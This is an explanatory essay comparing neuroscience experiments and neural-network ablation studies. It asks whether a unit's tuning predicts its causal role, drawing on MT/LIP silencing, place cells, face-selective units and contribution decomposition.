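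More evidence comes from V4, an area several stages further on. Arcizet, Jouffrais and Girard (2009), in *Coding of shape from shading in area V4 of the macaque monkey*, showed two monkeys pictures of lumpy spheres lit from four directions, along with flat-looking images made from the same pictures. Of the 119 cells that responded, 45% distinguished between the shapes and 55% between the lighting directions. Most cells were not very selective, with a median of 0.30 for shape and 0.31 for lighting on an index from 0 (no preference) to 1. About 78% responded differently to the solid-looking and flat-looking versions, but not consistently more to the solid ones. The cells' responses taken together did separate the two kinds of image, which fits the distributed code in Lehky and Sejnowski's network better than it fits a specialised "shading cell".

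*Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision* (2020) reports a stronger preference for solid shape. Roughly half of V4 neurons were more responsive and more tuned to solid shape, conveyed by shading or other cues such as reflections. Other V4 cells are tuned to both outlines and surfaces. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) describes earlier work in which single neurons had partly independent tuning for boundary shape and fine surface pattern.

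V4 depends heavily on signals that have passed through V1, so V1's edge-preferring cells probably contribute to these responses. But Chen, Srinath and Connor (2025) wrote in *Shape processing algorithms in V4 derived from neural network models* that almost nothing is known about how the brain computes information about shape fragments from lower-level inputs. Recordings like these also only describe tuning. If a V1 cell's receptive field doesn't determine its role, then a V4 cell's preference for solid shapes doesn't either. To find out what a V1 cell contributes, an experimenter would have to change its activity and see whether curvature judgements, contour detection, or both get worse.

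### Multiplying sensitivity by effect

In an artificial network with many layers, researchers can see every connection but can no longer read a unit's effect from its outgoing weights. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) combined a unit's projective and receptive fields into one number for each input, which they call the unit's contribution.

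The simplest version is

contribution of h = h · ∂y/∂h

where h is the unit's activity and ∂y/∂h is how much the output y changes for a small change in h. The first factor reflects the receptive field and the second the projective field. A unit that is very active but has no influence on y gets a contribution of zero, as does an influential unit that is silent.

The formula looks at the slope only at the network's current state, which can mislead. Melander and colleagues' standard method, Integrated Gradients, therefore follows the network from a baseline input to the real one:

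1. Choose one number to explain, such as the score of the class that the network ranks highest.
2. Change the baseline image into the real image in ten steps.
3. At each step, record how much the unit's activity changed and how strongly the score depended on that activity.
4. Multiply the two and add up the products.

With enough steps, the contributions of all the units in a layer add up to the difference between the scores for the real image and the baseline. For example, in the XOR network with input (1,1), h1 contributes 2 and h2 contributes −2, which add up to the correct output of 0. Setting h2 to zero removes that −2, so here the contribution matches the effect of the ablation.

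That match depends on the output being a plain weighted sum. Suppose instead that two units, a and b, are both at 1 and the output is a + b, capped at 1, which is roughly the situation of Cummins's two kidneys. A small change in either unit doesn't affect the output, so the simple formula gives both a contribution of 0. Integrated Gradients, starting from a baseline where both are 0, gives each a contribution of 0.5, because the output rises for the first half of the path and then stays at 1. This equal split seems reasonable, but 0.5 is not the effect of removing one unit. Removing one changes nothing, and removing both takes the output from 1 to 0.

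Melander and colleagues describe contributions as a direct causal measure. Contributions are closer to that than activity is, because they are calculated from the network's actual sensitivities. But the kidney example shows that a contribution can still wrongly predict the effect of an ablation, so contributions need to be tested against real ablations.

### Removing what contributes and removing what is active

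Melander and colleagues' main test case was ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Its units form channels, each of which detects one pattern at every position in the image. They calculated each channel's contribution on 50,000 images by adding up the contributions across positions. In every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activity was. Contributions can be negative, although activity in these channels can't, and some highly active units lowered the score of the class the network predicted.

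The "decomposition" in the method's name is a further step that uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few recurring patterns. The autoencoder found groups of channels that tended to contribute together, which Melander and colleagues call modes. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on the channels' activity to get a second set of modes. For each class, they took the mode that best tracked the class's presence, removed the channels with the most weight in it, and measured how well the network still recognised that class and others.

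For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the top two contribution modes, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows but left other classes largely unaffected. When only those channels were kept, the network could recognise little besides black widows. Across classes, contribution modes identified the important channels more reliably than activity modes did, and fewer channels had to be removed to abolish recognition of the target class.

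In the residual stream of ViT-B, a transformer that treats patches of an image as tokens, activity modes tracked the classes better than contribution modes did, and the tracking improved with depth. Choosing components by their tuning would therefore have favored the activity modes. Yet in the deeper half of the network, removing the activity mode that best matched a class damaged other classes more than that one. Removing contribution modes damaged the intended class more, increasingly so towards the last layers. Melander and colleagues suggest that the network represents a class partly in units that suppress it, much as some inhibitory neurons carry information about a visual feature while suppressing the response to it.

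The differences were smaller elsewhere in ViT-B. Removing all the neurons or all the attention heads in one block lowered performance by only about 10%, because the residual stream still carried the results of earlier blocks, so no choice of components within the block could lower it much. Contribution modes still did better than activity modes overall, but both stopped working in the neuron layers at the end of the network, even though both still tracked the classes well there.

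The comparison favored the contribution modes because they were calculated using the network's output score, while the activity modes were not. Melander and colleagues also built the contribution modes from positive contributions only, which excluded suppressive effects. A researcher could improve the activity method by discarding units that lower the score, but that would mean adding the projective field to it. A more serious limitation is that the tests removed groups of channels. They show that contributions are a better guide than activity to which group to remove, but not how closely one channel's contribution matches the effect of removing that channel alone.

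### Contributions in models of the retina

Melander and colleagues also applied the method to networks that predict how a retina responds to natural scenes. These networks have three layers, with eight channels in each of the first two, and their outputs represent 4 to 17 ganglion cells, the neurons that send signals from the eye to the brain. Earlier work had found that the activity of the hidden units closely matches recordings from retinal interneurons, the cells between the light receptors and the ganglion cells, even though the recordings were not used in training.

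A retina has no top-ranked class, so Melander and colleagues sought to explain a measure of how unexpected the ganglion cells' combined response was. The resulting modes drove different cells at different times. The researchers then calculated each ganglion cell's receptive field from moment to moment, as the sensitivity of its response to each part of the image. When several modes drove a cell at once, its receptive field depended on which modes were involved. Sometimes it had the familiar centre and contrasting surround, and at other times it was oriented or textured. A single map of such a cell's receptive field would average over these states.

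The retinal models were not ablated, so the evidence that contributions predict the effect of removing units comes only from the two image classifiers. For the retina, the modes are hypotheses about which interneurons act together to drive which ganglion cells. Testing one would mean silencing the matching interneurons in living tissue while the same scenes play, and checking whether the ganglion cells lose the responses that the model attributes to those interneurons.

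## Motion-sensitive neurons in the monkey brain

Neuroscientists can stimulate or silence a small patch of a monkey's cortex while the animal makes a visual judgement. Much of this work has focused on the middle temporal area (MT) and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). Neurons in MT respond to motion in a particular direction. LIP is at a later stage of processing, and its neurons change their firing as the monkey decides which way something is moving. LIP's activity predicts the monkey's answer better than MT's does, yet silencing MT has impaired the judgement far more than silencing LIP has.

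### The task and the two kinds of tuning

In the standard task, a monkey fixes its gaze on a point while dots flicker in a patch of the screen. Some of the dots move together in one of two opposite directions, and the others jump at random. The percentage that move together is called the coherence. The monkey reports the direction by looking at one of two targets and gets a drink if its answer is correct.

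Researchers summarise its choices with a curve that gives the probability of choosing a particular target when the motion towards that target has strength x (negative for motion the other way):

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α)))

The slope β measures the monkey's sensitivity to the motion. The midpoint α is the motion strength at which the monkey chooses both targets equally often, and it measures the monkey's bias. A monkey that can barely see the motion has a low β, whereas one that sees it well but favours the left target has a shifted α.

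An MT neuron fires most when something moves in its preferred direction within its part of the visual field. Neurons with similar preferences lie together in columns, so one electrode can stimulate many of them at once. An LIP neuron fires when the monkey prepares to look at a particular place, so experimenters put one of two targets there and show the motion elsewhere. While the monkey watches, the neuron's firing climbs if the motion favours that target and falls if it favours the other. The firing changes faster when the motion is stronger. *Motion perception* (Shadlen and Newsome, 1996) described some of the first such recordings.

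The two patterns suggest that MT represents the motion evidence at each moment and LIP represents the evidence accumulated so far. *Functional dissection of signal and noise in MT and LIP during decision-making* summarises this division of labour. There is good evidence that the neurons' activity resembles these quantities, but that evidence does not show whether the monkey's judgement depends on the activity.

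### Stimulating MT

Early experiments gave clear evidence that monkeys use MT neurons to judge motion. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) reviewed three findings: chemical damage to MT impaired the judgement, MT neurons were sensitive enough to the motion to account for the monkeys' performance, and electrical stimulation of MT changed the monkeys' answers. In the stimulation experiments, Salzman, Britten and Newsome passed a small current through clusters of neurons that shared a preferred direction, and the monkeys chose that direction more often. A label based on tuning thus correctly predicted the effect of increasing the neurons' activity, including its sign, which the label "AND detector" failed to do in the toy OR network.

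Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let monkeys answer whenever they were ready. Stimulating MT sped up decisions for the stimulated neurons' preferred direction and slowed decisions for the opposite direction. This suggests that the added signal entered a comparison between the two directions, and that the monkey decided once the evidence for one was strong enough.

However, the effects of stimulation varied greatly from site to site, and at many sites there was no significant effect. DeAngelis and Newsome (2004), in *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, suspected that a second kind of tuning was responsible. Most MT neurons also respond to binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that helps an animal judge depth. The direction task doesn't require judging depth, so earlier experimenters had not measured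 disparity tuning at their stimulation sites.

DeAngelis and Newsome stimulated 102 sites in three monkeys, using only parts of MT where direction tuning was consistently close to its strongest. At each site they did the following:

1. They measured how strongly the neurons preferred some depths over others, on an index where values near 0 mean hardly at all and values near 1 mean very strongly.
2. They set the dots to a depth that made those neurons respond almost as much as they could.
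3. They ran the direction task, switching on the current during the one second of motion on a random half of the trials.

In monkey S, stimulating a site with a depth index of 0.37 shifted the monkey's choices as much as making an extra 38.7% of the dots move in the neurons' preferred direction would have. Stimulating another site, with an index of 0.87, had no detectable effect, although its neurons were strongly tuned to direction and the dots were at the neurons' preferred depth.

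In monkeys S and T, stimulation had less effect on direction judgements at sites with stronger depth tuning (correlations of −0.69 and −0.52). Stimulating sites with a depth-tuning index below 0.5 almost always had a significant effect. In monkey R, the correlation was −0.025, and stimulating strongly depth-tuned sites often changed its direction judgements.

Monkeys S and T might have ignored depth-tuned neurons because those neurons carried a poorer direction signal. DeAngelis and Newsome couldn't rule this out directly, because they had not measured full direction-tuning curves at the stimulated sites. But in 571 separate recordings from MT, the strength of direction tuning was almost unrelated to the strength of depth tuning (a correlation of 0.09). Monkey T also later learned to judge depth instead of direction. In the depth task, stimulation had large effects at strongly depth-tuned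 sites and little or no effect at weakly tuned ones. So the current could influence this monkey's behaviour through depth-tuned sites, and whether it did depended on what the monkey was judging.

*Microstimulation of Neurons Distinguishes Neural Contribution to Perception* (2004), a summary published alongside the study, describes neurons tuned to both direction and depth as contributing little to the perception of motion. This was true of only two of the three monkeys. The exception, monkey R, could also detect weaker motion, with an average threshold of 16.1% coherence against 21.5% for monkey S and 22.8% for monkey T. DeAngelis and Newsome suggested that monkey R did better because it used more of MT, though one animal can't establish that explanation. A cluster with the same direction and depth tuning may contribute to the direction judgement in one brain and not in another, so a researcher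 can't determine its role from its tuning.

### Other stimulation that had no effect

DeAngelis, Cumming and Newsome (1998), in *Cortical area MT and the perception of stereoscopic depth*, warned that depth-tuned neurons don't necessarily contribute to seeing depth. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, give an example. When experimenters reverse the contrast of the pattern shown to one eye, so that bright dots in one eye match dark dots in the other, many neurons in the visual cortex respond consistently to the disparity, but viewers see no coherent depth. The neurons carry information that later stages apparently do not use for perception.

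Cicmil and Krug also review studies of human patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons. In one study, stimulation at two-thirds of the face-selective sites either produced face-related hallucinations or briefly disrupted the patient's ability to name familiar faces. In another, stimulation over the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, either had no effect or made the patient see a simple spot of light.

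The second group of sites may still have had a role in recognising faces. Patients differ, and a surface electrode activates a large volume of tissue without precise control. Cicmil and Krug suggest that later visual areas may need more complicated patterns of activity than a local current can produce. If stimulation has no effect, then, either the brain doesn't use the neurons or the experimenter may have activated them in a pattern the brain can't use. The DeAngelis and Newsome results are better evidence for the first explanation because the same method worked at neighbouring sites and, in monkey T, at depth-tuned sites when the task changed.

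### Silencing each area in turn

*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) compared MT and LIP in the same two monkeys. The main task used a grid of 19 small striped patches instead of dots. The motion came in seven 150-millisecond pulses. In each pulse, some patches drifted together while the others flickered, and the monkey had to report the net direction over all seven pulses.

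Katz and colleagues first recorded from 157 MT neurons and 200 LIP neurons, and both areas showed their usual tuning. To measure how well each neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice, they used trials with identical motion, so differences in firing could not come from the stimulus. The measure, called choice probability, is the probability that the neuron fired more on a random trial that ended in one choice than on a random trial that ended in the other. A value of 0.5 means the firing does not predict the choice, and 1 means it predicts the choice perfectly. Choice probability averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

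Those two figures are not quite comparable. According to the paper's methods section, the MT figure uses spikes from the whole period of motion, while the LIP figure uses a 400-millisecond window that ended 100 milliseconds before the eye movement. By then the monkey had probably made its decision, and an LIP neuron that only reflected the coming eye movement would also have scored well.

Katz and colleagues then silenced one area at a time with muscimol, a drug that inhibits nerve cells but spares fibres passing through the tissue. They injected 40 to 80 micrograms (mean 56.4), at the very high end of the range in earlier studies. In every session, electrodes about a millimetre from the injection confirmed that neurons had stopped firing, and the researchers estimated that the silenced region extended at least 2.5 millimetres from its centre. They placed the moving patches in the part of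 the visual field served by the silenced neurons when testing MT, and one of the two targets there when testing LIP.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Change in sensitivity (β) | −68.5% (p = 0.002) | −3.7% (p = 0.16) |
| Change in bias (α) | No systematic change | −0.4% (p = 0.93) |

In three of the MT sessions, the experimenters moved the patches outside the affected part of the visual field, and the monkeys' sensitivity returned to normal, so the drug had not just made them inattentive. Judging from the reported statistics, the LIP result doesn't rule out a loss of sensitivity of up to roughly 9%, but that is far less than the loss from silencing MT.

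Silencing LIP did affect behaviour in a second task. Two targets flashed briefly, and after a delay the monkey could look at the remembered position of either one for a reward. The monkeys chose the target on the side of the visual field opposite the silenced LIP less often, by 8.9% on average (each side of the brain deals mostly with the opposite side of the visual field). Their eye movements to that side also became less accurate, by 0.36 degrees. So LIP had a measurable role in choosing where to look when either choice was rewarded, but no measurable role in the motion judgement. This is consistent with Cummins's account of function.

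Katz and colleagues suggested that LIP's firing might follow the decision so closely because LIP receives the decision as feedback from elsewhere in the brain, or because the signals emerge from the monkeys' long training. They also allowed that LIP might contribute to the decision together with other areas that could make it without LIP.

A neuron's activity may correlate with choice because its random fluctuations influence the decision or because the decision influences the neuron. A recent study, *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, tries to separate these two effects by silencing local firing and checking which choice-related signals remain. It measured local field potentials, which are slow voltage fluctuations in the tissue, in MT for two monkeys that judged motion and in another visual area, V4, for two that judged form. It reports that signals from different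 sources appear in different frequency bands. Averaging them into one choice probability would hide this difference.

### Two replies about LIP

Katz and colleagues placed a target, not the motion, in the part of the visual field affected by silencing LIP, and noted that nobody had yet tested the reverse. Yang Zhou and David Freedman tested it in 2019 and found that silencing LIP impaired decisions more when the moving dots were in the affected region than when a target was.

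The University of Chicago's *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness is crucial to decision making* describes the task, in which monkeys looked at a green spot if the dots moved up and to the left, for example, and at a red one if they moved the opposite way. Decisions got worse while the drug was active and recovered after it wore off. The experimenters then recorded from the same group of neurons and found that their activity was strongly correlated with the kinds of decision the drug had impaired.

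Freedman concluded that LIP helps to interpret what the monkey sees, perhaps more than it helps to plan the response. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions*, a recent paper from his group, supports this conclusion. Monkeys sorted motion directions into categories and answered with an arm movement, and the activity of LIP neurons still reflected the category. This makes it harder to treat LIP's decision signals as merely a plan to move the eyes. The result is compatible with the finding that silencing the neurons that represent a target left the motion judgement intact.

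Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, challenged that finding more directly. They silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys. Two judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In three of the monkeys, they silenced LIP with muscimol. In the fourth, they used a virus to make LIP neurons produce a receptor that inhibits them when the drug clozapine is present.

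In the first 100 trials after silencing, all four monkeys chose the target on the opposite side less often than before (p ≤ 0.02 in each). The bias then faded. In sessions with a clear initial bias, monkeys at first chose correctly on only about 60% of trials when the target on the affected side was correct, compared with 80 to 100% when the other target was correct. This difference had almost disappeared by 500 trials. Some decline was likely by chance because these sessions were selected for their strong initial bias, but the decline was highly reliable in three monkeys and borderline in the fourth. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also became smaller over successive sessions on different days.

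Recordings showed that LIP itself remained silent throughout. At the end of the day, the experimenters offered two of the monkeys fruit on both sides at once, and both still strongly preferred the piece on the unaffected side. The monkeys had recovered on the task they had been practising, but silencing still affected their choice of fruit.

### Why Katz and colleagues saw no effect

Katz and colleagues should have had some chance of seeing a bias that faded over a few hundred trials. They looked for changes within and across sessions and found no evidence of compensation. In 13 of the 21 sessions, they tracked performance while the drug was entering the brain. In six further sessions, they put both targets on the affected side to limit any help from the opposite LIP, and again found no clear deficit.

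Jeurissen and colleagues think that the earlier experiment silenced too little of LIP. In their own monkeys, the relevant neurons extended over 6 to 10 millimetres from front to back, but a silenced region with a radius of 2.5 millimetres is only 5 millimetres across. They typically injected 160 micrograms of muscimol, nearly three times Katz and colleagues' average, and estimated that they had silenced about one and a half times as much cortex. A smaller injection of 64 micrograms had no effect on behaviour in one session, but the dose may not be the reason, because this was the monkey's fourth session and its bias was already shrinking.

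They also suggested that the conspicuous striped patches might have discouraged monkeys from accumulating evidence over time. *Functional dissection of signal and noise in MT and LIP during decision-making* offers some support for this, as it found that monkeys relied on the early part of the motion. These explanations are reasonable, but choosing between them would require varying the stimulus and the amount of silenced tissue separately.

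The deficit is also open to interpretation. Jeurissen and colleagues found a consistent change in bias but not in sensitivity. They argue that silencing one side should have this effect, because the LIP on the other side still represents the evidence for both choices. But Katz and colleagues found a similar bias in their free-choice task, where there was no evidence to accumulate. A bias against one target therefore shows that LIP influences the choice, but not that it does so by adding up motion evidence.

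### What compensation does to a null result

The downstream effect Δ(x), as defined for the toy networks, assumes that everything except the silenced component follows its usual rules. A monkey's brain can change its rules over several hours, particularly when the monkey is rewarded for correct answers. After n trials, the observed change in behaviour is more like

observed effect = Δ + r(n)

where Δ is the immediate effect of losing the component and r(n) is the effect of whatever the rest of the brain has changed since. At first r(n) is close to zero. If it grows until it equals −Δ, behaviour looks normal, and an experimenter who measures only then will get the same null result as if the component had never contributed anything. Jeurissen and colleagues could see the difference because they analysed the first 100 trials separately. Averaging over all 500 would have diluted the bias, and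 starting with a later session might have hidden it.

Redundancy, as with Cummins's two kidneys, can produce a null result without any such change, because Δ is zero from the start. An experimenter can't detect this redundancy by looking at early trials and would have to silence the redundant components together. In a related effect in language models, called self-repair, later components compensate for one that a researcher has removed.

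Compensation can also happen too fast to detect by comparing early and late trials. Jeurissen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used light to suppress neurons in MT and found compensation within a single trial. They don't know what took over from LIP in their own monkeys. It could have been the remaining part of LIP, LIP on the other side of the brain, or areas in the frontal cortex with similar activity. Recording from those areas while the bias fades would help show which one did.

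A deficit can also mislead, because silencing one area may disrupt distant areas that depend on it. Predicting the form of the deficit in advance can reduce this risk. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* makes such a prediction for the superior colliculus, a structure below the cortex that helps control eye movements. If the colliculus detects when the evidence has reached the level needed for a decision, silencing one side should make monkeys require stronger evidence for choices towards the affected target. A model fitted to the monkeys' choices and response times estimated this increase at 31.9%. A general loss of accuracy would have been much weaker evidence that the colliculus detects this level.

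## Place-like and face-like units in image-recognition networks

A monkey's brain can compensate for a silenced area within hours, but an artificial network's weights stay fixed unless someone retrains it. Researchers who remove some of a network's units therefore also decide how much the rest can adapt. This choice helps to explain why two studies of similar image-recognition networks seem to contradict each other. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, concluded that units tuned to places have no special importance for knowing where one is. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, found that silencing units tuned to faces or scenes caused specific and fairly predictable recognition failures.

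### Spatial tuning without navigation

The hippocampus and the areas around it, which support memory and navigation, contain spatially tuned neurons. A place cell fires when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, a head-direction cell when it faces a particular direction, and a border cell when it is near a wall. Grid cells fire at regularly spaced points across the floor. These names describe the cells' tuning, but many neuroscientists also think the cells underlie an animal's sense of location. Luo and colleagues asked whether similar tuning would appear in a system that has nothing to do with navigation.

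A simulated animal roamed a square area inside a virtual laboratory room. The area had 289 locations (17 × 17) with 24 views each, one for every 15 degrees of turn, which made 6,936 pictures. Networks built to name the objects in photographs processed these pictures one at a time. Most of the results come from VGG-16, but the tests also included ResNet-50, a vision transformer, and untrained copies with random weights.

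They then applied criteria that researchers use for spatial cells to every unit:

- A place unit needed at least one place field, an area of activity covering between 10 pixels of the map and half of the square.
- To measure directional tuning, they gave each of the 24 directions an arrow whose length was the unit's average activity when the animal faced that way, and averaged the arrows. If a unit responds equally in all directions, the arrows cancel.
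- A border unit had to be much more active near one of the walls than in the middle, with a score above 0.5 on an index that compares the two.

Many units in both early and late layers of VGG-16 passed the tests. Most units were tuned to more than one of these properties, and a large share were tuned to both place and direction, as some hippocampal neurons are. The untrained networks also contained units of all three types. Unlike Lehky and Sejnowski's network, which had learned a task that made its bar-like receptive fields useful, these networks had not learned anything.

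### Removing units and retraining the decoder

Luo and colleagues also measured how well a linear decoder, which is a weighted sum of the activities of a network's units, could predict the animal's location, heading and distance from the nearest wall. They fitted the decoder on some locations and tested it on the rest. Even with untrained networks, its errors were far smaller than those from guessing at random or always guessing the centre of the square. Neither guess uses the pictures, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the decoder did than one that worked directly from the pixels.

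Luo and colleagues next ranked the units in a layer by the strength of their spatial tuning, excluded the top-ranked units, and fitted a new decoder to the rest. Excluding even a large proportion of the most tuned units hardly increased the error, and excluding the same number at random had about the same effect. They inferred that the tuned units have no special role in spatial cognition.

In a short conference version of the paper, Luo and colleagues call this procedure "lesioning". But a lesion in a brain does not come with a new set of connections fitted to the surviving cells. The AND network from the first section shows why this matters. Its output is simply h2, so forcing h2 to zero makes the output 0 for every input, and the network can no longer detect (1,1). Suppose someone instead discards h2 and fits a new linear readout to h1 alone. The best fit is

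−0.25 + 0.5 · h1

which gives 0.75 on (1,1), 0.25 when one input is on, and −0.25 when neither is. With a cut-off at 0.5, it classifies all four inputs correctly. The information was available in h1 all along, but the original network gave h1 a weight of zero. Retraining the readout tests whether the remaining units contain the information, while leaving the readout alone tests whether the system was using the removed unit. In terms of the formula for the silenced monkeys, observed effect = Δ + r, fitting a new decoder makes the compensation r as large as the remaining units allow.

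The exclusion experiment also left the networks themselves unchanged. Object-recognition networks do not output the location a picture was taken from; Luo and colleagues added that capacity with the decoder. They did not test whether the place-like units contribute to the trained networks' own capacity to recognize objects. On Cummins's account, the units could have an important role in object recognition regardless of how excluding them affects a location decoder.

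Another analysis ranked units by the size of their coefficients in the original decoder, which are the nearest thing here to a projective field. Excluding the top-ranked units increased the error much more, even with a new decoder, although decoding was still possible with a high proportion of the units removed. A unit's outgoing weights were therefore a better guide than its spatial tuning to whether the other units could replace it.

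### The reviewers' objections

The journal eLife posted the paper on 28 August 2024 with three reviews and a provisional response. Its editors called the findings important but the direct evidence for the conclusion incomplete. eLife labelled this version "Not revised", meaning the text had not been changed in response to the reviews.

Some of the reviewers' objections to *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* concern the units' tuning. Real spatial cells keep working in the dark, where a network that depends on pictures would have no visual information. When an experimenter moves a landmark, an animal's head-direction cells all shift their preferred directions together, including those that prefer to face away from the landmark. Units that each respond to something in the current picture would not do that. One reviewer thought that the network's border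 units looked more like detectors of a wall seen from a particular angle. Another asked about grid cells, which the study did not look for.

Other objections concern the units' role. One reviewer argued that decoding position from a large number of weakly tuned units is unsurprising and does not measure spatial cognition. To support the claim in the title, Luo and colleagues would need to silence the tuned units in a network that navigates and test whether it could still navigate. The reviewer also complained that they had ignored experiments in which researchers manipulated place cells in living animals.

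Luo and colleagues replied that the reviewers had mistaken a null model for a theory of the brain. They argued that anyone who claims a special role for a newly discovered cell type should first check whether the same tuning appears in a system without spatial abilities. They had not set out to explain every finding about spatial cells. They also defended linear decoding as standard practice in neuroscience and planned further tests with different rooms and with pictures blurred to match a rodent's poorer eyesight.

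This reply is a good argument against inferring a cell's role from its tuning. If networks with random weights contain place-like units, then finding place cells in a hippocampus is weak evidence that the animal navigates by them. But as a reviewer pointed out, a null model has to match the recordings quantitatively before it can account for them, and Luo and colleagues had not made that comparison. The reply gives much weaker support for the word "superfluousness", since tuning that has no role in one system may have one in another. Luo and colleagues mention that damage to the hippocampal formation has not consistently impaired navigation in a specific way. This is relevant evidence, but damage on that scale isn't limited to place cells.

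### Stimulating place cells in mice

One experiment the reviewer cited did single out place cells. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (2020), Robinson, Descamps and colleagues trained mice to run along a two-metre virtual track with their heads held still. To get sugar water, a mouse had to stop in the reward zone, a particular stretch of the track, wait three seconds and lick at least three times. If it licked more than ten times elsewhere, it failed the trial.

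The researchers had altered neurons in the hippocampus so that they glowed when active and fired when a laser struck them. This let them find the place cells and then stimulate chosen ones. They recorded about 605 neurons per session, of which about 141 had a place field on the track. In each session they targeted either place cells with fields in the reward zone, place cells with fields near the start, or neurons without place fields. Whenever the mouse reached the middle of the track, they stimulated the targeted group for one second. Only about 14 of the targeted place cells responded in a typical session.

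Stimulating the reward-zone cells made the mice lick more in the middle of the track, where licking earned nothing (p = 0.0098, 12 sessions). Stimulating start-zone cells did not, and neither did stimulating neurons without place fields, although more neurons responded in those sessions. The increase in licking was larger when more reward-zone cells responded (R² = 0.34, p = 0.046), but the total number of stimulated neurons did not predict it.

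Mice also slow down and lick in the reward zone, so its place cells might have signalled that it was time to lick rather than where the mouse was. The start-zone cells provide some evidence against this. When Robinson and colleagues stimulated them in the middle of the track, mice ran past the reward zone more often than in the reward-zone sessions, as if they thought they had further to go. The label "place cell" therefore roughly predicted the effect of stimulating the cells, as direction tuning did at many sites in MT.

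These results show that place cells can influence where a mouse acts, but not that a mouse would get lost without them. Stimulation tests whether activity is enough to change behaviour, and the mouse may have other ways to find the reward. For grid cells, there is also evidence from disruption. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews experiments in which selectively disrupting grid cells impaired path integration, the ability to track one's position from one's own movements.

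### Silencing face-selective units

The human visual cortex has regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, and neuroscientists disagree about whether each region is a specialised module or part of a code spread over the whole area. To study this question, Prince and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older image-recognition design, on 1.2 million photographs with no labels for faces or any other category. The training pushed the network to give matching outputs to two distorted copies of the same photograph, and kept different parts of the output from duplicating one another.

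The researchers used a method from brain scanning to find selective units. They showed the network 288 pictures from each of several categories and called a unit face-selective if it responded reliably more to faces than to every other category. In one late layer, 35.7% of units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words. In an untrained network, 14.6% were, but these units were more weakly selective, and their preferences did not carry over to a second set of pictures. Testing Luo and colleagues' untrained networks in a second room would be a comparable check on their place-like units.

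The network could not yet name anything, so Prince and colleagues added a linear readout and trained it to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They then did the following:

1. They froze the network and the readout.
2. They set every face-selective unit in seven successive layers to zero.
3. They measured the change in accuracy for each of the 1,000 categories, without any retraining.
4. They repeated this for the body-, scene- and word-selective units.

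The researchers counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's top five guesses. By this measure, the network was 61.5% accurate before any silencing. Silencing the face-selective units lowered accuracy by an average of 53.2 percentage points on the ten categories it affected most. Silencing scene-selective units raised accuracy on those same categories by 2.4 points. The researchers chose the ten categories using half of the test images and measured the effect on the other half, to avoid picking categories that ranked highest by luck.

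The units' labels did not indicate which categories the network would recognize less accurately when the units were silenced. None of the 1,000 categories is "face", and silencing face-selective units most impaired the recognition of several dog breeds and of objects that often appear with people, such as seat belts. Silencing word-selective units impaired the recognition of insects, padlocks and wallets. Activity was more informative than the label, because the more strongly a category had activated a group of units before they were silenced, the more accuracy on that category fell, with a correlation of −0.61 for the face-selective units and −0.57 on average across the four groups.

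Part of that correlation is expected because, as with h2, silencing units can do little damage on inputs that barely activate them. But when Prince and colleagues silenced random groups of the same size, the damage hardly varied between categories and the correlation almost vanished, so the units' shared tuning mattered. A correlation of −0.57 leaves about two-thirds of the variation in damage unexplained, which fits Melander and colleagues' finding that activity is a useful but imperfect guide to what a unit contributes.

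The results held with an ordinary readout that could use every unit. This check was needed because the researchers had added the original readout themselves and trained it to use few connections, which could have made each category depend on a handful of units. In a separate test, they silenced face-selective units only in the first five layers, and the sixth layer's response to faces dropped sharply compared with its response to other categories. That drop occurs inside the network and does not depend on the readout.

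### Average accuracy and accuracy on one class

Prince and colleagues' result also seems to conflict with an influential earlier one. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly each unit in several image classifiers preferred one class, then removed units and measured the effect on the network's overall performance. Selective units were no more important than unselective ones. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the more selective units were somewhat less important (a rank correlation of −0.428).

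A reply the same year, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), confirmed that removing one unit barely changes accuracy averaged over all classes, but found that it often causes a large drop in accuracy for a few of them. For example, removing a unit that responded to beds greatly impaired the recognition of bed-related scenes.

Average accuracy can hide large losses in a few categories. If ten categories out of 1,000 each lose 53.2 points and the others lose nothing, the average falls by only about half a point. Removing a unit could easily lower the average more if it slightly impaired every category. A unit's selectivity may therefore be a good guide to which categories depend on it, but a poor one to how much it matters overall.

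The result also depends on how many units are removed. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that another group got the same result as Morcos and colleagues when it removed single units, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when it removed many together. Redundancy could explain the difference, as with Cummins's two kidneys.

| | Units removed | Retrained afterwards | Outcome | Did tuning predict importance? |
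|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | The most spatially tuned units in a layer | The decoder | Average error in location, heading and wall distance | No |
| Prince and colleagues | All units selective for one kind of image, in seven layers | Nothing | Accuracy on each of 1,000 categories | Yes, moderately |
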